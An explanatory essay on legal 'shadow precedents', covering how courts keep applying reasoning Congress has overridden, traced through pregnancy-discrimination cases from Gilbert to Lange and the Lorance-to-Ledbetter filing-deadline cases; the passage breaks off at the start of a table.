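# Shadow precedents: how courts keep applying reasoning that legislatures have overridden

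## Why an overridden decision does not disappear

A shadow precedent is a court decision whose result a legislature has undone with a new statute, but whose reasoning judges still apply to disputes the new statute does not mention. The legal scholar Deborah Widiss named the phenomenon in *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers* (2009), drawing her examples from US federal law on employment discrimination. Typically, the Supreme Court interprets a statute, and Congress disagrees and amends it. Some years later, a judge hears a similar case that the amendment does not quite cover and must decide how much of the old decision still applies.

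An amendment of this kind is an *override*, a statute that supersedes a court's interpretation of an earlier statute. An *overruling* is a decision in which a court rejects an earlier decision of its own or of a lower court. Only courts can overrule, but members of Congress tend to say they are "overruling" a decision when they pass an override, which obscures why shadow precedents exist.

### How a court's reading becomes part of a statute

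Statutes use general words, and their drafters cannot foresee every dispute. When two parties disagree about what a word covers, a court has to settle on a meaning to decide the case. Lawyers distinguish the *holding*, which is what the court decided on the facts before it, from the *rationale*, which is the reasoning about the statute's words that led to that decision. American appellate judges write out their rationale in detail, and later judges apply it to facts that seem similar in the ways that matter, so it can affect cases well beyond the original dispute.

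Justice Elena Kagan wrote in *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015) that the U.S. Supreme Court's interpretive decisions "effectively become part of the statutory scheme", and that Congress may change them like any other part. Justice Stevens explained in *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994) that when the Court construes a statute, it is stating what the statute has meant "continuously since the date when it became law". Lower courts that had read the statute differently had therefore been wrong all along.

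*Kimble* shows how reluctant the Court is to abandon such a reading. Stephen Kimble held a patent on a toy that let children shoot foam string from their palms like Spider-Man. Marvel bought the patent for a lump sum plus a 3% royalty with no end date, then later came across a 1964 decision in which the Supreme Court read patent law to forbid royalties on sales made after a patent expires. Kimble asked the Court to drop the 1964 rule. Scholars broadly agreed with him that such royalties more often help competition than hurt it, and the majority saw no error in their economics but kept the rule. Kagan wrote that people who dislike a reading of a statute "can take their objections across the street" to Congress. On this view, the Court can leave a doubtful reading in place because Congress has the power to correct it.

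Lower courts cannot weigh the question themselves. Almost everyone accepts that they must follow the Supreme Court, as *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts* notes. The appeals court in Kimble's case complained that the 1964 rule was counterintuitive, but applied it. In 2002, Judge Richard Posner thought that the rule's critics were right but that his court was bound by it "no matter how dubious its reasoning strikes us". Lower courts also may not treat a precedent as no longer binding because the justices look likely to abandon it. According to *Disfavored Precedent as a Challenge for the Lower Federal Courts* (2026), the Supreme Court began in 1989 to admonish them against this "anticipatory overruling".

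### What Congress can change

The Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws and leaves courts to interpret them. Congress can therefore undo a decision it dislikes only by enacting new statutory text. In the next identical case, that text replaces the old holding as effectively as an overruling would.

Overruling a decision and overriding it affect its rationale differently. When the Supreme Court overrules its own reading of a statute, it declares that the earlier majority misread the words, and lower courts can no longer rely on that reading, whatever the facts. An override by Congress adds or changes words in a particular place in the statute, and applies only to what those words cover. Widiss points out that the precedent technically stands until a court considers how the override affected it.

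Scholars long assumed, without checking, that an override eliminates a precedent as an overruling does. William Eskridge's standard definition of an override, from 1991, included statutes that wipe out a holding "just as a subsequent Court would overrule an unsatisfactory precedent". Widiss objected that this equivalence should be tested. *After the Override*, her later study with Broughman, found that citations to a decision fall far less after an override than after an overruling.

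Overrides are uncommon but not extremely rare. Eskridge counted about a dozen overridden Supreme Court decisions per Congress between 1975 and 1990, and about twice as many from lower courts. Each override had to get past committees, both chambers and a possible veto, usually while the winner of the lawsuit lobbied against it. Fewer than a tenth of the bills introduced in Congress become law. An override is therefore solid evidence that Congress disliked something about the decision, but much weaker evidence of what it disliked.

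### Same statute, related statute

Widiss defines a shadow precedent as one whose "central holding has clearly been repudiated by Congress" but which remains influential. The name alludes to *Peter Pan*, in which Peter's shadow lives apart from him. She distinguishes two types, which match the two ways courts ordinarily use a precedent about a statute.

In the type she calls "substantive", Congress has overridden the Court's decision on one situation, but a judge applies that decision's reasoning to a related situation under the same statute.

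In the "related statutes" type, the judge applies the overridden reasoning to a different law with similar wording. Employment law has many such statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. When Congress banned age discrimination in 1967 and disability discrimination in 1990, it reused much of Title VII's language, and courts often presume that the same phrase means the same thing in each law. Suppose the Supreme Court interprets a phrase in Title VII, and Congress responds by amending Title VII but not the age statute, which contains the same phrase. A judge with an age case may conclude that the old decision still controls it, even though the decision no longer governs Title VII.

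### Three things a narrow override can mean

Congress often drafts an override to cover little more than the case that provoked it. An invented example from outside employment law helps show what such a narrow override leaves open.

A town has a rule: "No vehicles in the park." For years, local judges have applied it by asking whether an object, as its owner was using it, endangered pedestrians. A warden then fines a woman for riding her bicycle, and the state's highest court upholds the fine. The majority reasons that a vehicle is anything on wheels that carries a person. A dissenting judge would have limited the word to things with a motor. The townspeople are annoyed, and the council adds one sentence to the rule: "A bicycle is not a vehicle." The next summer, the warden fines a man on a kick scooter, which has wheels and a rider but no motor.

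The council's sentence may be an *exception*. On this reading, the council accepted the court's definition in general and took bicycles out of it. A scooter has wheels and carries a person, so the man pays.

Or the sentence may reject the reasoning as well as the result. On this reading, the council thought the wheels-and-rider test was wrong and agreed with the dissenter, and it mentioned bicycles only because the lawsuit was about one. A kick scooter has no motor, so the man owes nothing.

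The override may also be a *clean slate*, meaning that the council wanted the law back as it stood before the high court decided the bicycle case. The judge then has to hear evidence on the old question about danger, and may uphold the fine if the man was racing through a crowd or cancel it if he was riding slowly along an empty path.

All three readings fit the council's sentence, but each leads to a different result for the man on the scooter. The choice of reading also affects related statutes. Suppose the town has a separate rule against vehicles in the cemetery, which the council did not think to amend. Under the exception reading, the decision that the council overrode for the park would still keep even bicycles out of the cemetery.

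Widiss, who sets out these three possibilities, found that the Supreme Court had never clearly said which is correct or how a judge should choose among them. Courts decided case by case and often chose the exception, and they may sometimes be right. Stevens observed in *Rivers* that a legislative response does not by itself show that Congress thought a decision wrong. Congress may think the decision read the old law correctly and simply want a different law from now on. A judge who knew this had happened would have no reason to discard the old reasoning where Congress had left the old words alone.

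### Why judges lean toward the exception

Part of the explanation is an old rule of thumb, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* (to express one thing is to exclude others). Courts that use it infer that a legislature that names one item meant to leave out the items it did not name. The council named only bicycles when it could have named scooters, skateboards or everything without a motor, so by this reasoning it must have meant the others to remain vehicles. The same argument applies to the cemetery rule, because the council could have amended both rules when it amended one.

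The inference has some force when a legislature writes a statute from scratch. If the original rule had banned "cars, trucks and motorcycles", a reader could fairly suppose that its drafters had considered what moves through parks and chosen which things to ban. But an override responds to a particular decision. The council named bicycles because a court had ruled on a bicycle, and its members may never have considered scooters.

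Widiss also has a deeper objection. Suppose that "vehicle", properly understood, never included bicycles. Then the council's sentence added nothing to the rule as the council understood it, and was necessary only because the court had said otherwise. Repeating one consequence of a rule to correct a misunderstanding does not deny the rule's other consequences, but a court that applies *expressio unius* reads the correction as if it did.

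Legislation is the product of bargaining, however, and a majority that could agree on bicycles might have split over scooters. A judge who reads the amendment generously may hand one faction a victory that it could not win by vote. Widiss concedes the risk but would still reverse the default, so that judges presume Congress rejected the reasoning unless something indicates otherwise. Some narrow texts may record a deliberate limit, but the bargaining argument does not show that most do, and judges who apply *expressio unius* assume that all of them do.

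A lower-court judge must apply the law as Congress enacted it, and she must also follow the Supreme Court unless Congress has clearly superseded its decision. In a case that the override does not mention, these duties conflict. If she drops the old reasoning and a higher court disagrees, it will reverse her for ignoring binding precedent, but if she keeps it and Congress disagrees, Congress would have to pass another statute. Widiss thinks judges naturally worry more about the higher court. The exception reading lets the judge fulfill both duties by following the override where its text applies and the precedent everywhere else.

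The justices do not face the same pressure. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Kimble* that when it abandons a reading of a statute, it most often cites later legal developments, including further action by Congress, that have removed the basis for the decision. An override may be such a development. But a trial judge who notices that Congress has removed the basis for a precedent has no power to overrule it on that ground, and may feel bound to wait for the Supreme Court to act.

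Widiss also allows that some judges may follow the overridden precedent because they prefer its result. Such a judge can call the override narrow and say the precedent still binds her, without admitting her preference. It is hard to tell her from a cautious judge on the basis of a single opinion, because both would write the same thing.

### Proper reliance and the disputed kind

Courts are often right to rely on an overridden decision, because one decision can settle several questions and Congress may object to only one of the answers. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Supreme Court set a standard for cases in which an employer had both lawful and unlawful motives. It also held that acting on stereotypes about women can violate Title VII. Congress overrode the standard in 1991 but left the ruling on stereotypes in place, and Widiss notes that courts properly continue to follow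 that ruling.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 led to several of the best-documented disputes over shadow precedents. Congress passed it after a series of 1989 decisions cut back employees' rights and President George H. W. Bush vetoed a stronger version in 1990. The Act overrode twelve Supreme Court decisions on employment discrimination and related attorneys' fees. Justice Stevens remarked that Congress had rarely, if ever, responded to so many decisions in a single law.

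Other citations of overridden decisions are proper because of timing. An override normally applies only to events that happen after it takes effect, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. In *Rivers*, two garage mechanics sued the trucking company Roadway Express, alleging that it had fired them in 1986 because of their race. In 1989 the Supreme Court read the civil rights law they relied on so narrowly that it did not cover firing. Congress amended the law to cover it in 1991, while their appeal was pending, but the amendment did not apply to their case. The 1989 reading still governed events before the amendment took effect because, as Stevens explained, a court that construes a statute settles what its words had meant all along, not only what they will mean from then on.

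An overruling, by contrast, typically applies at once to every pending case, including cases about older events, as Widiss explains in her later article *Communication Breakdown* (2020). For some years after an override, judges will rightly cite the old decision in cases about events before the amendment. The old reading should fade out as those cases end, and its continued use in them does not justify applying it to later events.

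Congress can also deliberately make an exception in the text, with a phrase such as "provided however" or by writing part of the Court's rule into the statute and replacing the rest. A judge who then applies what remains of the rule is following Congress's instructions.

Reliance on the old precedent is disputed in the remaining cases, where the events took place after the override, the old reasoning would decide the outcome, and the new text neither mentions the situation nor shows whether Congress meant to keep that reasoning. Widiss argues that following the precedent in these cases defeats the purposes of following precedent. People in similar positions are treated differently depending on whether the amendment happened to name their situation. Employers and employees cannot predict which standard a court will use. Judges must also keep working out the implications of a decision whose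 main holding Congress has overridden.

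## Pregnancy discrimination: the reasoning of General Electric v. Gilbert after 1978

In 1978 Congress amended Title VII to override General Electric v. Gilbert, a Supreme Court decision about pregnancy. Five years later, the Court said that Congress had rejected Gilbert's reasoning as well as its result. This settled which of the three readings of the override was correct, but some lower-court judges still used the old reasoning. It also survived in constitutional law, where Congress could not override it, and in 2025 a federal appeals court used a closely related argument to decide a Title VII case.

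### How excluding pregnancy came to count as neutral

In *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a disability plan that paid General Electric employees 60% of their normal weekly earnings for up to 26 weeks when a sickness or accident unrelated to their job kept them from working. The plan paid nothing for absences due to pregnancy, and several women at the company's plant in Salem, Virginia, sued under Title VII. One of them, Emma Furch, began a pregnancy leave in April 1972, lost the baby, and two weeks into the leave went to the hospital with a blood clot in her lung. The company also refused her disability benefits for the clot, because its coverage for new disabilities ended when a pregnancy leave began, although employees who went on strike kept that coverage for another 31 days.

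The women won at trial and on appeal, and all six federal appeals courts that had considered the question took their side. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, noted that Title VII forbids employers to "discriminate" because of sex but does not define the word. He looked for a definition in decisions on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. He wrote that Congress had not necessarily meant to copy those decisions, but that they were "a useful starting point".

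Two years earlier, in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the Court had upheld a California disability insurance program that also left out pregnancy. A footnote explained that the program divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons", and that the second group included both sexes. The Court reasoned that California had therefore classified people by medical condition rather than by sex.

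Rehnquist applied the same test to General Electric's plan, which he called "nothing more than an insurance package, which covers some risks, but excludes others". It covered men and women for the same risks, he reasoned, and pregnancy was an additional risk that only women faced. If excluding pregnancy were discrimination, he argued, an employer with no disability plan at all might also be discriminating, because women would be uninsured for more risks than men.

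Under Gilbert, employees could win by showing either that the exclusion was a pretext for discriminating against women or that the package as a whole was worth more to men. The Supreme Court majority found proof of neither. The company's figures suggested that women received more, because in 1971, even with pregnancy excluded, the plan cost $112.91 for each insured woman and $62.08 for each insured man.

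Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, disputed that the plan was neutral. The plan covered prostate operations, vasectomies and circumcisions, which only men undergo. The majority had called pregnancy voluntary, but the company also paid for sports injuries, attempted suicides and elective cosmetic surgery. Brennan argued that the majority's test would treat a plan as equal even if it excluded every ailment that affects only or mainly women, because men and women would still have the same coverage on paper.

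Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented separately, thought the text of Title VII was enough to decide the case, because the Congress of 1964 could not have relied on a footnote the Supreme Court wrote ten years later. He also thought the majority had described the two groups wrongly. Because insurance deals with future risks, the plan separated people who might become pregnant from people who could not, which he considered the main difference between women and men.

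### The 1978 Act and the Supreme Court's reading of it

Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act within two years of Gilbert. The Act added a definition to Title VII under which discrimination "because of sex" or "on the basis of sex" includes, but is not limited to, discrimination because of "pregnancy, childbirth, or related medical conditions". A second clause requires employers to treat women affected by those conditions the same as other people "similar in their ability or inability to work".

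The committees that wrote the bill sided with the dissenters in *Gilbert*. The House committee wrote that "the dissenting Justices correctly interpreted the Act", and the Senate committee quoted both dissents with approval in its report. Widiss notes that speakers in the debates repeatedly said they wanted to return the law to what it had meant before the decision. Scholars call this a *restorative* override, in which the legislature denounces a court's reading of a law as contrary to what the legislature originally meant.

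In *Newport News Shipbuilding & Dry Dock Co. v. EEOC* (1983), the Supreme Court had to decide how far this rejection went. After the Act, a Virginia shipyard gave its female employees full hospital coverage for pregnancy. For male employees' wives, it still capped its coverage of most hospital charges for an ordinary delivery at $500, though it covered their other hospital stays much more generously. A male employee complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and the agency took the position that the shipyard was discriminating against married men.

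The Act's second clause was about female workers, so it could not settle a claim by men. The Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress had also rejected "the test of discrimination" from *Gilbert*, and held by seven votes to two that it had. Stevens, now writing for the majority, said that Congress had "unambiguously expressed its disapproval of both the holding and the reasoning". Members of Congress had mostly discussed female workers, but he refused to infer that they meant to confine the Act to the problem that had prompted it. Without the *Gilbert* test, less coverage for pregnancy was less coverage because of sex. Since an employee's spouse was always of the opposite sex, a plan that covered wives less fully gave male employees a lesser benefit than female employees.

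Stevens added in a footnote that the ruling relied on the 1978 Act "only to the extent that it unequivocally rejected the *Gilbert* decision", and otherwise on general Title VII principles. The men won because *Gilbert*'s reasoning was wrong, not because the Act mentioned them, so a lower court could not fairly dismiss the rejection of that reasoning as a passing remark.

### Breastfeeding and contraception

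Widiss found that judges still applied the *Gilbert* test. In *Wallace v. Pyro Mining* (1990), a federal trial judge in Kentucky saw "no significant difference between the situation in *Gilbert*" and a claim about breastfeeding. He reasoned that the plaintiff's claim had to rest on "some change in the law after *Gilbert*". He looked for that change in the wording of the 1978 Act, decided that the Act did not list breastfeeding, and ruled against her. The appeals court affirmed without approving or disapproving of his use of *Gilbert*. In *Martinez v. NBC* (1999), a New York judge held that Title VII does not cover distinctions among people of one sex based on a characteristic immaterial to the other sex. He wrote that *Gilbert* had "made clear" this point more than twenty years earlier.

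A hypothetical case shows where this reasoning differs from that of the dissents. A warehouse refuses to let a woman take short unpaid breaks to express milk, though it allows them for any other bodily need, such as injecting insulin or resting a bad back. She sues in a court that, like the one in Kentucky, does not regard lactation as a medical condition related to childbirth. The new definition therefore does not help her, and she must show that the warehouse discriminated "because of sex" in the original sense of those words.

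A judge who follows the *Gilbert* majority divides the staff into lactating women and nonlactating persons. Because the second group includes both sexes and everyone may take breaks for the same list of needs, the judge concludes that the warehouse distinguished by bodily condition rather than sex, and rules against the woman.

A judge who follows the dissents compares what the policy gives to each sex. Men can take breaks for every bodily need they might have, while women can take them for every need except one that only women have. The policy therefore discriminates on its face, and the woman wins unless the warehouse has a defense that Title VII recognizes. She would have a much harder case if the warehouse allowed nobody any breaks, because it would then treat her no worse than the men.

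The two judges agree about the list that Congress added in 1978 but disagree about words that have been in Title VII since 1964. The Supreme Court had already said that Congress sided with the Gilbert dissenters on those words.

Judges divided in a similar way over contraception. *Erickson v. Bartell Drug Co.* (2001) was the first federal decision on whether an employer's health plan could leave out prescription contraceptives. The judge in Washington state conceded that Congress had chosen the words of the 1978 Act with *Gilbert*'s facts in mind. But he wrote that by passing the Act, Congress had "embraced the dissent's broader interpretation of Title VII", so "mere facial parity of coverage" did not excuse a plan that omitted a benefit designed for women. The EEOC had reached the same conclusion in December 2000. When Widiss wrote in 2009, the only federal appeals court to have ruled on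 the question had disagreed. In *In re Union Pacific Railroad Employment Practices Litigation* (2007), the Eighth Circuit held that contraception was not "related" to pregnancy, and that the railroad had not discriminated by sex, because its plan covered contraception for neither men nor women. The court thought it irrelevant that prescription contraceptives were available only for women and that women bore the risk of pregnancy.

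*Union Pacific* is weaker evidence of a shadow precedent than the breastfeeding cases, because a judge who had never read *Gilbert* might still conclude that a plan refusing contraception to everyone treated the sexes alike. In the breastfeeding cases, *Wallace* and *Martinez*, the judges cited *Gilbert* as the reason for the result. Both rulings came from trial courts, however, and did not bind other judges. They show that some courts kept using *Gilbert* after the 1983 decision, but not how often. In 2020, *Communication Breakdown* still described the lower courts as divided over both contraception and breastfeeding.

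### The case for reading the 1978 Act narrowly

Rehnquist made the best argument for the narrow reading in his *Newport News* dissent, which Justice Lewis Powell joined. He accepted that Congress disliked the result in *Gilbert*, but he argued that Congress could override a decision "in whole or in part" and had enacted a text about pregnant employees. That text redefined "because of sex" but did not redefine "discriminate". Committees and individual members had praised the *Gilbert* dissents, but Congress "as a body" had never voted on that praise. In his view, the Supreme Court, not Congress, was overruling *Gilbert*.

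He could also point to signs that Congress had limited the act deliberately. The Senate committee had noticed that some employers insured spouses, and had left the question of their coverage to "existing title VII principles". Harrison Williams, the bill's principal sponsor, answered "Exactly" when Orrin Hatch asked on the Senate floor whether it applied only to women who were themselves pregnant employees.

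Judges in the breastfeeding and contraception cases could also note that, without the phrase "but are not limited to", an employer might have argued that sex discrimination now meant only pregnancy discrimination. The phrase rules out that argument, but it does not establish that the definition covers lactation or contraception.

This is a fair reading of the phrase, but it does not require judges to follow *Gilbert*. If the new definition leaves open what else counts as sex discrimination, a judge has to interpret the original words, and the *Gilbert* majority's interpretation is only one of those possible. Stevens also answered the arguments from the legislative record. He read the exchange between Hatch and Williams as concerning plans that replace lost wages. And when the committee referred to existing principles, it could hardly have meant the principles of a decision that the bill's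 supporters said had misread Title VII.

Rehnquist was right that a committee report is not a statute, and in 1978 a careful judge could have agreed with him. Lower courts no longer had that choice after the Supreme Court's 1983 decision. Judges who felt bound by the Court's reading of Title VII had to follow that decision too, and it was the "change in the law after *Gilbert*" that the judge in *Wallace* had asked for.

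The law on breastfeeding has since moved toward the employees. In *EEOC v. Houston Funding* (2013), a debt collector named Donnicia Venters said that her employer fired her after she asked to use a breast pump at work. The trial judge ruled against her, reasoning that her pregnancy-related conditions had ended when she gave birth. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It held that firing a woman because she is lactating is sex discrimination, since it burdens her in a way no man could experience, and that lactation is also a medical condition related to pregnancy. A concurring judge noted that Title VII still gave Venters no right to special breaks or facilities.

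Congress provided such rights in December 2022. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act requires employers with at least fifteen employees to make reasonable accommodations for limitations related to pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions, unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The PUMP for Nursing Mothers Act entitles most employees to break time and a private space to express milk for a year after the child's birth. The woman in the warehouse could now probably win without arguing about *Gilbert*. But neither law changed Title VII's definition of sex discrimination, so a claim about a condition that no statute names still depends on how the judge reads Title VII's original words.

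### The constitutional decision that Congress could not amend

*Gilbert* took its test from *Geduldig*, which the 1978 Act did not affect. *Geduldig* interpreted the Constitution, so only a later Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment could override it. The reasoning that Congress had removed from Title VII therefore remained good law in equal protection cases, much as an overridden test in voting law survived in constitutional cases.

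For a long time this had little practical effect. In her opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *Lange v. Houston County* (2025), Judge Robin Rosenbaum counted only two times before 2025 that the Supreme Court had expressly revived *Geduldig*'s reasoning. The first was in a 1993 case about blockades of abortion clinics. The second was in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), where the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and cited *Geduldig* to show that a law does not classify by sex merely because it regulates a procedure that only one sex can undergo.

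The Court then used *Geduldig* at greater length in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025). Tennessee had barred doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria, the distress that can arise when a person's sex at birth does not match their gender identity, but doctors could still prescribe the same drugs for other conditions. The majority again divided people into two groups: minors who would seek the drugs for the forbidden purpose, all of whom were transgender, and minors who might seek them for other purposes, who included both transgender and other young people. As with pregnancy in *Geduldig*, the Court concluded that Tennessee had removed certain diagnoses from the conditions the drugs could be used to treat and had not classified anyone by transgender status.

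*Skrmetti* was a constitutional case, but the challengers also relied on *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination under Title VII. The *Bostock* test is to change only the employee's sex and ask whether the employer would have acted differently. In *Skrmetti*, the Court assumed without deciding that this test could apply outside Title VII, and applied it to a transgender boy who wants testosterone for gender dysphoria. If his sex at birth were male instead of female, he still could not have the drug, because he would still have no diagnosis for which Tennessee allows it. The Court concluded that his sex was not the cause of the refusal. It thus used a constitutional case to explain how to apply a Title VII precedent.

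### *Lange* and the return to Title VII

Anna Lange, a transgender woman, is a sheriff's deputy in Houston County, Georgia. The county's health plan paid for her hormones and specialist visits but excluded surgery for a "sex change". *Lange v. Houston County* (2026), a Harvard Law Review comment, recounts that in 2022 a trial judge ruled for Lange under Title VII but followed *Geduldig* on her constitutional equal protection claim, finding that the exclusion classified by medical condition. A three-judge appeals panel upheld the Title VII ruling two to one. After *Skrmetti*, the full Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling eight to five.

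Judge Andrew Brasher wrote for the majority that the county would not pay for a sex change for anyone, male or female, but would pay for the same procedures after cancer or a car accident. The plan therefore drew a line based on "medical use", as Tennessee's law had. One of the dissenters objected that this revived *Gilbert*. Brasher replied in a footnote that the earlier cases concerned pregnancy, and that the opinion "says nothing about *Geduldig*, *Gilbert*, or the Pregnancy Discrimination Act". In his view, the Eleventh Circuit was following the account of *Bostock* that the Supreme Court had given earlier that year.

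Judge Jill Pryor dissented for all five judges in the minority. She wrote that the majority "commits the same error the Supreme Court did in *Gilbert*" by bringing equal protection reasoning into a Title VII case. She compared the 1976 opinion's description of a plan as a package that covered some risks and excluded others with the 2025 majority's description of a plan that drew "a line between certain treatments, which it covers, and other treatments" that it did not. Congress had rejected that argument in 1978, she wrote, and the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Newport News* that Title VII protects everyone from sex discrimination, not only pregnant workers. She also did not think *Skrmetti* bound the Eleventh Circuit on the point, since nobody in that case had brought a Title VII claim.

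Rosenbaum agreed with Pryor about the law but voted with the majority. She wrote that *Skrmetti* "effectively imports the reasoning of" *Geduldig* into Title VII, although Congress had amended Title VII to ban that reasoning, and she cited Widiss on the purpose of overrides. She imagined a man whose unwanted facial hair worsens his gender dysphoria. If only his sex were different, he would be a woman with unwanted facial hair, a doctor would diagnose hirsutism, and the health plan would pay for treatment, so sex does decide the outcome. She thought the *Skrmetti* majority had avoided this result by reasoning about diagnoses instead of the individual, as *Bostock* required.

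Rosenbaum nevertheless saw a conflict between two Supreme Court precedents, and a lower court must then follow the one that applies more directly. *Newport News* was about pregnancy, while *Bostock*, as *Skrmetti* had explained it, was about transgender people, so she concluded that the Eleventh Circuit had to rule for the county. Her choice shows that the duty to obey the Supreme Court can work strongly against an override, even when the judge knows the override's history. She set *Newport News* aside as a pregnancy case, although the justices in that 1983 decision had refused to limit the 1978 Act to the problem that prompted it.

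The comparison between *Lange* and *Gilbert* is not exact, because only women become pregnant, while both men and women may want the surgery that Houston County excluded, and the county would refuse them both. The dissenters in *Gilbert* objected to singling out a condition that only one sex has, and their reasoning is not enough by itself to condemn such a plan. Lange also needed *Bostock* and the premise that an employer cannot single out transgender people without taking their sex into account.

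The Harvard comment, *Lange v. Houston County*, examines a decision that judges make before applying the *Bostock* test, which is whether gender dysphoria is part of sex or a separate fact. A judge who considers it separate holds it constant, so changing the employee's sex makes no difference. If it is part of sex, changing one changes the other. Unlike a cancer diagnosis, a diagnosis of gender dysphoria cannot be stated without referring to the patient's sex, so the comment argues that Title VII should treat the condition as part of sex, as Congress did with pregnancy. The *Gilbert* and *Lange* majorities instead treated a condition closely tied to a protected group as a neutral medical category.

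It is uncertain whether other appeals courts will follow the ruling. Paikowsky and Peña note in *Denial of Gender-Affirming Care Does Not Qualify as Sex Discrimination* that it conflicts with other recent federal decisions holding such exclusions unlawful. Judge Kevin Newsom, who joined the Eleventh Circuit majority, wrote separately that he did not read the ruling as merging Title VII with equal protection law, since the two have different texts and tests. He still thought the court could not ignore what the justices had said about *Bostock*, even if they had not needed to say it.

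Congress could respond to *Lange* by amending Title VII again, either to name gender dysphoria, as it named pregnancy in 1978, or to define sex to include medical conditions defined by reference to sex. Either amendment would govern employers, but courts could still apply *Geduldig* in constitutional cases, and the justices could again use such a case to explain what a Title VII precedent means.

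## Deadlines for suing: from Lorance to Ledbetter and after

In the pregnancy cases, lower-court judges kept applying an overridden decision after the Supreme Court had told them that Congress rejected its reasoning. In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), the Supreme Court itself relied on one of its own overridden decisions. It used *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies, Inc.* (1989), a case about seniority, to hold that a woman had complained too late about unequal pay. Congress overrode *Ledbetter* in 2009 with a statute about pay, much as it had overridden *Lorance* with one about seniority. Courts then had to decide whether *Ledbetter*'s reasoning still applied to other claims.

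### When the clock starts

An employee who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC. She has 180 days "after the alleged unlawful employment practice occurred", or up to 300 days if she first goes to a state or local agency. The rule is easy to apply when a company fires someone, but harder when an employer's decision costs the employee money or a job several years later. The unlawful practice could be the original decision alone, or it could also include each later occasion when the decision hurts her.

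By 1989, the Supreme Court had decided both ways on whether workers could sue over losses that stemmed from earlier discrimination. In *United Air Lines v. Evans* (1977), an airline had forced out a flight attendant because she married, then rehired her years later without credit for her earlier service. In *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980), a college had denied Ricks tenure and given him a final one-year contract. The Court held that both had filed too late, because the deadline ran from Evans's dismissal and from the day the college told Ricks it had denied him tenure. It treated their later losses as only consequences of those acts. But in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), where a pay gap between black and white workers dated from before Title VII, the Court held that each paycheck that gave a black worker less was a new violation.

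*Lorance* fell between these cases. Workers at an AT&T electronics plant had always kept their full plant seniority when they were promoted to tester, a better-paid job. Most testers were men, but more women began to qualify in the 1970s. On July 23, 1979, the company and the union agreed to base testers' seniority only on their time in that job. In the 1982 downturn, three women lost tester jobs they would have kept under the old rule. They filed charges in April 1983, alleging that the company and the union had changed the rule to protect the men.

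Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that the women were too late. The new rule treated men and women alike on paper, so in his view the only discriminatory act was its adoption in 1979. Even a 300-day deadline would have expired by May 1980, about two years before AT&T demoted the women. Scalia acknowledged that each demotion could be treated as a new violation, but said that *Evans* and *Ricks* ruled this out. He distinguished *Bazemore* in a footnote. An employer that openly gives men twice as much seniority as women discriminates every time it applies the rule, he wrote, but one with a neutral-looking rule discriminates only when it adopts it. He also worried about the other testers, who might have planned around their seniority for years before someone challenged the rule.

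Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the women had no reason to sue in 1980. Two of them had not been testers when the rule changed. He saw no difference in intent between an openly discriminatory rule and a disguised one, and thought the majority was rewarding employers "ingenious enough to cloak their acts of discrimination". The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, had also argued that the time limit should start running when the employer applies the system to the employee. Justice Stevens still believed that the Court had decided *Ricks* wrongly, but he voted with the majority because the Court's reading, not his own, "becomes a part of the law".

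### The override of 1991 and its limits

Congress overrode *Lorance* in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The new text applies "with respect to a seniority system" that an employer adopted in order to discriminate. An unlawful practice now occurs when the employer adopts the system, when a person becomes subject to it, and when its application injures someone. The Supreme Court had chosen the first of these dates, the appeals court in *Lorance* the second, and the dissenters the third. The rule holds even if the wording of the seniority provision does not reveal the discriminatory purpose, which removed Scalia's distinction, at least for seniority.

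The text does not mention pay, promotions or any other employment decision. The Republican senators who sponsored it addressed this gap in a memorandum, which Widiss quotes. They complained that some lower courts had begun to apply *Lorance* outside seniority cases, for example against employees who challenged promotion policies or sued under the age discrimination law. They wrote that the new legislation "should be interpreted as disapproving" that extension.

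A judge who preferred the narrow reading could answer with the drafting history. The vetoed 1990 bill contained a general rule that the clock for any unlawful practice would start when the practice occurred or when the employer applied it in a way that harmed the employee, whichever came later. The House passed similar language in 1991, but the final Act left it out. This omission could be a deliberate limit of the kind that makes *expressio unius* persuasive. Widiss thinks it is not, because a legislator could think *Lorance* wrong and still oppose a general rule that might also have exposed employers to late claims about many other actions. The memorandum supports her, since the senators who wrote it had sponsored the narrower wording that became law, although Congress did not enact the memorandum itself.

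### *Ledbetter* and the footnote about *Lorance*

Lilly Ledbetter worked for Goodyear from 1979 to 1998. By the end she earned $3,727 a month, while the men in the same job earned between $4,286 and $5,236. She filed a charge in 1998, and a jury agreed that her supervisors had given her poor evaluations because of her sex, which had kept her pay down. An appeals court threw out the verdict because she could not show intentional discrimination within the 180 days before her charge. The New York Times reported that several other appeals courts had accepted the EEOC's more relaxed view of the deadline. The Supreme Court took the case to settle the disagreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009).

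Ledbetter lost by five votes to four. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that each decision about her pay was a separate act with its own deadline, and that later paychecks carried forward the effects of those decisions without resetting the deadline.

An invented example shows why the starting date matters. On March 1, 2001, in a state with a 180-day limit, a supervisor marks down a woman's evaluation because of her sex, and the company sets her salary below that of men doing the same work. It never reviews her salary again. On September 3, 2004, a colleague tells her what the men earn. She retires on June 30, 2005, and receives her last paycheck that day.

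| When the clock starts | Date in the example | Last day to file |
|---|---|---|
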